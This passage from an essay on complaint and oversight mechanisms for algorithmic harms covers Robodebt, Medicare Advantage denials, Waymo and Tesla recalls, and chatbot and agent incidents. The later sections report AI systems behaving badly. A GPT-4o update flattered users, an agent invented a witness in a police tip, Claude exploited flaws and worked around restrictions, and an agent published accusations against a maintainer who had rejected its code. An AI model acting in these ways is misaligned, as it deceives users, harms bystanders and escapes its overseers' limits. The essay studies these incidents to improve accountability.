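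But the report did not decide whether averaging was a lawful way to establish a debt. It also accepted that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. That means little when the information is incomplete. If the department knows only that the woman earned A$26,000 in a year, A$1,000 a fortnight is an accurate average, but the debt is still false. The investigators examined the rules the system followed, but they could have learned more by taking a random sample of averaged debts, collecting the payslips and counting how many debts disappeared when recalculated.

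InDaily notes that the government then used the report to defend the scheme. A complaint body that does not address the main question can therefore leave complainants worse off than if it had said nothing, because the agency can defend itself by citing an independent review.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the departments involved had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legal basis. Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful. The Ombudsman's staff rightly suspected a legal problem and asked about it, but they depended on answers from the departments they were investigating.

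A court case stopped the scheme more than two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. The following year it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

Most of the five factors favoured the complainants. The harm was clear, everyone knew which agency was responsible, the press covered it heavily, and the department could have gone back to asking employers for records. But the scheme existed to bring in money, and the Ombudsman could only recommend changes. This fits the researchers' claim that publicity and clear harm can't substitute for enforcement.

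### Medicare Advantage: most appeals succeed, but few people appeal

An appeals process that can reverse decisions avoids the Ombudsman's weakness, at least for the people who use it. Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of its members have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. If it refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal to the insurer.

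The latest figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), both analyses by KFF, an American health policy research organisation.

| | 2024, all insurers | 2025, six largest insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% of standard and 10% of urgent requests |
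| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Not published |
| Appealed denials overturned | 80.7% | 67% (standard requests only) |

The two columns weight insurers differently, so they don't show that insurers became stricter. For 2025, KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members, which gives more influence to UnitedHealth, the largest. UnitedHealth receives relatively few requests per member and denies a high share of them. The 2024 figure counts every request equally, which gives more influence to insurers such as Elevance, which receives three times as many requests per member as UnitedHealth and denies a small share of them.

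The 2024 figures are better for studying appeals because they include the number of denials. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of those denials and left about 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of the appealed denials, at least in part.

The 80.7% success rate may not apply to the denials that nobody appealed, because the appealed cases are not a random sample. If it did apply, insurers would have wrongly refused nearly three million more requests. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, so the unchallenged denials may be sounder on average. They could also be less sound, because the sickest patients and those with the least help may be the least able to appeal, however strong their cases.

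On these figures alone, the share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. The low figure assumes that every unchallenged denial would have survived an appeal, and the high figure assumes that none would have.

A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The patient would still have waited for care, but because of missing paperwork rather than the insurer's poor judgement.

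A regulator could narrow this range cheaply by drawing 500 unchallenged denials at random and having independent doctors review them with complete records. If the doctors would reverse 100 of them, the share they would reverse among all unchallenged denials would probably be between 17% and 24%, or more than 600,000 requests.

Appeal results can already help a regulator decide which insurers to investigate. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51%. Either Centene's first decisions are unusually poor or it often asks for documents that arrive only on appeal, and both would be worth investigating. A regulator can also compare insurers' denial rates without waiting for appeals. In June 2024 some insurers denied 0.4% of requests for care in a skilled nursing facility and others as many as 23%, according to a government inspector's report described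 in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Differences between patients could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

But nobody outside the insurers can see which treatments account for the reversals, because the government has collected only totals for each contract. An insurer could lose every appeal about one kind of therapy and keep refusing it, since each successful appeal corrects only one case. The government is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

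Medicare Advantage has a safeguard that other complaint channels could copy. If the insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to consider the first appeal more carefully. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has this automatic review. The programmes differ in other ways, so the safeguard may explain only part of the higher reversal rate.

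None of the figures separates automated decisions from human ones, so it is largely unknown how much of this involves AI. KFF notes that insurers use AI to review requests and thinks faster technology partly explains why insurers typically answer within about a day, but that does not show whether software recommended the denials.

In the best-known allegation, a class action filed in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of wrongly refusing care on the basis of an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only advises human decision-makers, and asked the court to limit the evidence it had to hand over. A judge refused in September 2025, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. UnitedHealth had the highest denial rate of the large insurers in both years, but we can't attribute this to nH Predict without knowing which decisions the tool influenced. A patient who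 wins an appeal gets the treatment but may never learn whether an algorithm was involved.

### Tesla owners and the road safety regulator

Drivers usually know when software has made a mistake on the road, and in the United States they can report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a regulator that employs engineers. NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, upgrade that to a fuller engineering analysis and, if it finds a safety defect, order a recall. Anyone can also petition the agency to investigate, and it must grant or deny the petition.

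A few complaints can be enough to start a safety investigation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of a child car seat after five reports that its chest clip had broken into pieces. It opened another on burns from Ford Explorer airbags after eight owner complaints and four reports filed under its early-warning system. A case about Honda engines that failed to restart had drawn 701 complaints by the time it became an engineering analysis. An engineer can buy the same car seat and test its clip, but a single loan refusal reveals so little that Dai and colleagues needed hundreds of reports to find patterns.

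Owner complaints helped to start an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) also cites crash reports that companies must file and media stories as reasons for opening the case, which began on 7 October 2025 and covered about 2.88 million vehicles. Drivers had described cars running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The 58 reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Reuters (2025).

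NHTSA's list, published with the case, gives reference numbers for 44 reports in its complaint files. If owners filed all 44, they supplied about three-quarters of the evidence at that stage. On 3 December NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) as part of its assessment of whether FSD could reliably detect and obey signals, signs and lane markings.

Mandatory crash reports can reveal problems that owners' complaints miss. Another FSD investigation, which began in October 2024, concerned fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility. When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency learned of two from the manufacturer, seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and none from owners. Drivers can notice and describe a car running a red light even if nobody is hurt, but they may not know that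 it has failed to detect something in fog until it crashes, and perhaps not even then.

People who don't own the car can also raise concerns. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. It opened a review 16 days later, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). Opening a review doesn't mean that the agency agrees. It recently rejected another Tesla petition, which did not concern driving software but alleged that an electronic flaw caused sudden acceleration in an estimated 2.2 million cars. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency rejected it because it found no evidence that the flaw had caused the incidents it examined.

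Outsiders have a harder time judging what complaints about FSD have achieved. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's driving systems was reportedly on. That does not show that the system caused the crash, and nobody outside Tesla and the agency can check, because parts of the federal records are blacked out.

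### Waymo and the school buses

The record is much fuller for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off.

NHTSA learned of that incident through the media. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October based on one report, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Its investigators reasoned that similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

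The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that by 20 November the district had found 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. The district wrote to Waymo asking it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. NHTSA's head of defect investigations then wrote to Waymo about the district's letter, asking whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had fixed the software and whether it would file a recall.

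Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

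It is hard to credit the school district with the correction, because every affected car had it by 17 November, three days before the district's letter. Waymo says its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September and its engineers found the cause in October. It decided on 30 October to send out the correction. The federal investigation may have sped this up, but Waymo might have acted anyway. The district's evidence could have influenced the later decision to call the correction a recall, which put it on the public record and made Waymo answerable to NHTSA for whether it worked.

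The district's most useful contribution was to report that the violations continued after Waymo said it had updated its software. Waymo assured the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations came after that, according to Government Technology. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. But Waymo said in December that it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and the violations continued in January.

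One of them shows why a software correction was not enough. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigation board. Nobody was hurt, and cameras on the bus helped investigators establish what happened.

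Earlier evidence also suggested that Waymo's explanation did not cover every case. The company said the fault appeared only with the August release, which most cars received in mid-September. But Austin's count began in August, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. The recall may therefore have fixed one cause and left others.

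Austin's school district repeated its request for a halt in January. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Austin had counted 19 within three days of the update being finished, so the total must be much larger than the 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta that Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) cites. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and was still open in early December.

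Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Later changes may have solved the problem, but schools close for the summer and a car can break the law without being cited, so a review of bus footage from this autumn would be better evidence. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two other faults: entering closed motorway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

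### Why the complaints about cars went further

Waymo changed its software within eight weeks of the first known incident, but the Australian government took almost three years after complaints surged to stop using income averaging. One reason is that Waymo had much less to lose. It could correct every car remotely and keep operating, whereas the government had to abandon its method and eventually return the money.

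The regulators also had different powers. NHTSA can order a recall, so a company that recalls its cars voluntarily knows it could be ordered to if it refuses. The Ombudsman had no such power. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer must follow an independent reviewer's decision in each case, but a patient's appeal doesn't oblige it to change how it decides later cases.

NHTSA's engineers can also examine a vehicle, while the Ombudsman's staff had to ask officials whether the scheme was lawful. But NHTSA still relied at first on Waymo's word that the correction worked, and companies do not always tell regulators everything. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Cruise, another driverless taxi company, did not at first tell Californian regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.

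The school district had evidence that Waymo did not control. Its buses already carried cameras to catch violations by human drivers, so it could count Waymo's violations before and after the update without the company's help. The Australians who received false debt notices also had independent evidence in their payslips and bank statements, but it was scattered among thousands of people and the Ombudsman did not collect a sample.

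An AI complaint body could get some of the same advantage by testing decisions itself. For a benefits system, it would need the power to draw a random sample of cases, obtain the records behind them and recalculate the results. It should repeat the test less than a year after the agency announces a correction.

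## Chatbots and agents: harms that users report, welcome or never see

Usually only the user sees what a chatbot writes, whereas bystanders and cameras on a school bus can catch a car that ignores the bus's stop arm. A complaint channel for chatbots therefore depends on users recognising the harm. Sometimes they do. In April 2025, users' objections helped to get a faulty model withdrawn within days.

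### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update scored well on prepared questions, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

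Users soon complained about the model's tone. OpenAI spent the weekend studying how people used the update and what they said about it. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

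Few of the corrections in the banks' record came nearly as fast, but the circumstances helped here. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could all compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI had also kept the old model, so restoring it was easy. We can't tell how much the complaints contributed, because OpenAI was watching its own data too.

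Users were also complaining about a sudden change. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so the version it restored may have been sycophantic too, though less so. People who have only used a flattering chatbot have nothing to compare it with.

### How approval ratings made the fault worse

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For most of them, a thumbs-down is the closest they will come to filing a complaint. OpenAI began using these ratings to train the model.

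In this kind of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and receives a score for each. The training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful, and the developer decides how much each signal counts.

As a made-up example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings count for a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins by 9.25 to 8.25. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 13, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

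OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new signal from ratings, and that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish measurements separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Training on ratings also makes them unreliable as a warning of harm. A company that has trained a model to win approval should expect a high approval rate whether or not the answers are good. It would be safer to keep some feedback out of training and have people read it for signs of harm. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

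### What consumers told the Federal Trade Commission

Some people who felt harmed by ChatGPT complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. For *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly the year up to the summer of 2025. Many concerned ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel and fake ChatGPT sites. One person blamed the chatbot's cleaning advice for burned skin.

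Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints in full, and at least six alleged psychological harm. It chose those eight because they were disturbing and did not say how many of the other 85 alleged such harm, so the proportion can't be applied to the whole set. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia had gone more than 24 hours without sleep, convinced that assassins were after them.

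Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed the names. One is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT helped to write it. A chatbot that agrees too readily will also agree that it has harmed someone, so an investigator would need the original conversation as well as the user's account.

The number of complaints is tiny compared with the number of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. The company said the estimate was uncertain, and it does not mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. If one in ten of these people lived in the United States and the chatbot had made only one in a hundred of those worse, that would be 560 people among a single week's users, compared with 93 complaints in a year on all subjects,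 from refunds to delusions.

Some of the people affected had recognised the harm but went elsewhere. The Human Line, a support group that began with a handful of people talking on Reddit, had around 200 members by January 2026, including friends and relatives as well as users (Michigan Public, 2026). Others may not have known whom to tell. The mother in Utah had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for it.

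The FTC is a poor substitute for a company complaints office because it does not respond to each complaint. It puts complaints in a database that law enforcement agencies share, and uses them to choose investigations and warn the public. When FedScoop published *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the database had about 200 complaints about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The agency would not say whether it was using them to investigate any of these companies.

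Investigations did follow. In September 2025 the FTC ordered companies that offer companion chatbots to answer detailed questions, according to its *Order to File a Special Report*. The seven companies had to describe how they handle complaints and give monthly figures on reports about their chatbots' output, broken down by topic and age group, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Those figures could show how many people complain to the companies but not to the FTC.

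In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI about users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports.

Consumers' complaints were probably not the main cause of any of this. FTC commissioner Meador cited press reports about chatbots and suicide when he supported the 2025 study. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the later investigation to the companies' own disclosures that their AI agents had broken into outside websites. Complaints may have helped out of public view, but nobody has shown that they did.

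### Flattery that people prefer

The users who objected to GPT-4o in April 2025 may have been unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often chatbots side with people who ask for personal advice, and how people react when they do.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the humans did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

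Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 2,400 people. Some participants read about an imagined dispute, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive flattering or less flattering answers. Those who got flattery became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

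The experiments measured what people intended shortly after a conversation, not whether their relationships suffered, and some participants may have changed their minds later. But because participants were assigned at random, the results are hard to explain by stubborn people choosing flattering chatbots. The friend or partner on the other side of the dispute never hears an apology, and since they were not in the conversation, they have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

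*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found a similar preference in real use. The researchers used automated analysis to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and looked for ones that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own values with the chatbot's judgement, or leading them to act against those values. For instance, Claude might confirm a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or write a whole message to a partner that the user then sent unchanged.

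They checked how users had rated such conversations, using separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Some of these conversations also showed signs that the user had already adopted the belief or acted on the advice.

| What the conversation could distort | How common the severe form was | Ratings when there was a risk | Ratings when the user seemed to have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
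| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Software made these judgements about the potential for harm, and Anthropic did not follow the users to find out what happened to them. Users rate few of their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. Still, people rated the more harmful behaviour more highly in both studies, which used quite different methods. Cheng and colleagues controlled which answers people saw, but in an artificial situation, while the Anthropic researchers studied real conversations without random assignment.

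A channel that waits for dissatisfied users will therefore miss much of this harm, because these users have not recognised that they were harmed, the step Felstiner and colleagues call naming. Ratings dropped after people had acted on bad advice, which suggests that asking users again later would reveal some of the harm. A company could contact a random sample of users a few weeks after they had asked for advice on a relationship or a job and ask how things had turned out, much as the call centre in Telangana phoned farmers. This would not reveal distorted beliefs, because someone who still believes the chatbot will still be pleased with it.

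Relatives and friends may notice harm that the user cannot see, as the mother in Utah did, so a complaint channel for chatbots should accept reports from them. They rarely have the conversation, and the company can't simply show it to them. But the company could review it and decide whether to change how the model responds, without telling them what the user wrote.

Randomly checking conversations also works, but the sample has to be large. If severe distortions of reality occur in one conversation in 1,300, an inspector who read 500 conversations would have about a 68% chance of finding none. Anthropic could measure such rare cases because it used software to read the conversations.

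Complaints can push a company towards the more harmful model. Some of the complaints FedScoop reported came from people upset that OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. One person described shaking uncontrollably and being unable to eat, and said a psychiatrist had changed their medication as a result. That distress deserves a response, and OpenAI could have given people more warning. But a regulator that only counted complaints might conclude that OpenAI should bring the model back, so it needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on user satisfaction.

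### A false murder tip

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or writing and running code, can also harm people who have never used a chatbot. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, Philadelphia's police asked for information about an unsolved murder.

On 18 July the model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms.

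The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

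No complaint channel could have found this tip, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about it. A better spam filter would not have helped, and a worse one might have increased the harm without making its cause any clearer. If the tip had reached a detective, she might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist, or suspected an innocent person who had been on that street, and she would probably have blamed the tip on a prankster.

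The tip was one of several incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic says that the known cases had minimal real-world effects and that it notified each government agency involved.

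Searching a company's own logs can find harms that no victim could report, but it is a large job and easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for more serious cases, in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A person working full time would need more than 75 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each.

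This wider search found no other cases as severe. But the company chose what to search for and used its own model to judge the results. If a company never searches its logs, or doesn't publish what it finds, outsiders can't check the logs themselves.

### An attack by an agent with no known operator

Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had harmed him, but not who was running it. He is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, which is widely used charting software. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

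Shambaugh replied in public, but he did not know whom to ask for a correction or who could stop the agent from writing about him again. The model's provider might not have known either, since people can run agents on their own computers and combine them with models from several companies. Someone who said they were the operator later contacted him anonymously.

Shambaugh was well placed to defend himself, since he understood how agents work and many programmers read his account. A shop owner who finds a page of invented accusations about her business may not suspect that an agent wrote it. The platform hosting the page could remove it, which might be enough of a remedy for her, but the agent's operator could publish it elsewhere the same day.

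### Disclosure, identifiers and notice

To complain, anyone harmed by an agent needs to learn of the harm, know that an AI system acted, and have a way to reach whoever is responsible. The Philadelphia police met none of these conditions until Anthropic contacted them, and Shambaugh lacked only a way to reach the operator.

The agent's software could automatically attach a label to anything the agent submits or publishes, disclosing that it came from an AI. A police website could then put labelled tips in a separate queue, or refuse them. Disclosure should not depend on what the model writes, because a model that invents a witness can also omit that it is an AI.

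An identifier would connect an agent's actions to its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses such identifiers along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Identifiers could work like car number plates. Anyone could see the agent's number, but only a registry would hold the operator's name, which it would disclose to a complaint body that had evidence of harm. The complaint body could also count reports about the same agent or the same underlying model, which would make the patterns described by Dai and colleagues easier to find.

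Neither measure helps someone who never sees what the agent did. If a company finds in its logs that its agent has sent false information about a person or entered someone's system, it should have to notify those affected by a deadline, and say what happened and where to complain. Anthropic notified the agencies in its report, but it chose when to do so. It did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable as long as the people affected know, but a false tip to a police department can also affect the victim's family, who might want to know about it too.

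The privacy objections are serious. If an agent carries the same number everywhere, websites could combine their records and learn what its owner reads, buys and asks about. Someone who uses an agent to complain anonymously about an employer could be identified. Chan and colleagues also warn that these measures could concentrate power in whoever holds the information. An agent could instead carry a different number on each site, with only the registry able to connect them, but the registry would then be an attractive target for hackers and governments.

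Identifiers also cost money, and the worst operators would ignore them. A large provider can add one to every agent it hosts, but a hobbyist running a downloaded model may have no registry to join. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but an operator could make the agent pose as a human. To prevent that, websites would have to make human visitors prove they are human, and everyone would lose some privacy.

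A rule would avoid much of the burden if it required identifiers only for agents that companies host for others, or that can publish, make payments or submit official forms. That rule would have covered Anthropic's test, but perhaps not the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Notices also need a threshold of seriousness, because important notices would be hard to find if a company reported every mistaken click.

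### Harm that cannot wait for a complaint

Even with all of this, a complaint comes after the harm. That is tolerable when an agency can reverse a decision or a company can restore an old model. But if an agent shuts down a hospital's computers or helps someone release a pathogen, the damage may be done before anyone can complain. Preventing such harm requires tests before release, limits on what a system can do, and monitoring that can stop it while it is acting.

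Reports can also be very slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in a public database that relies mostly on news coverage, and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. Complaints made directly to a regulator should arrive sooner, but delays could be longer for software agents, which are much harder to observe than self-driving cars.

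As of May 2026, only the EU and California had rules requiring companies to report some serious incidents themselves, with New York's to follow in 2027. These rules are narrow. The EU's exclude many harms that most people would consider serious, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). California's cover only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm and loss of control.

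Public incident databases don't fill the gap, because they favour dramatic events over harm that is slow and spread out. Mengesha and colleagues searched one for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024, and between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Most entries describe a single person, so almost all of the increase must come from three broad accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The count rose mainly because organisations published estimates, so the increase is a poor measure of how much more dangerous chatbots had become.

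Complaints can still help prevent a disaster if the same fault causes minor incidents first. Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its October report was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Using a link-shortening service to get past a limit does little damage, but the same behaviour in a model with more access could do a great deal of damage.

The chance of a timely warning depends on the reporting rate. Suppose that one in every 1,000 incidents is disastrous and the rest are minor. If people report 1% of the minor ones, there is about a 91% chance that a report will arrive before the first disaster. If they report only 0.1%, as in the earlier example of a million decisions, the chance is about 50%. These figures apply only if the disaster has the same cause as the minor incidents, and some disasters may come without warning. The report also has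 to reach someone who can recognise its importance, as NHTSA's investigators did with the first report of a Waymo car passing a school bus.
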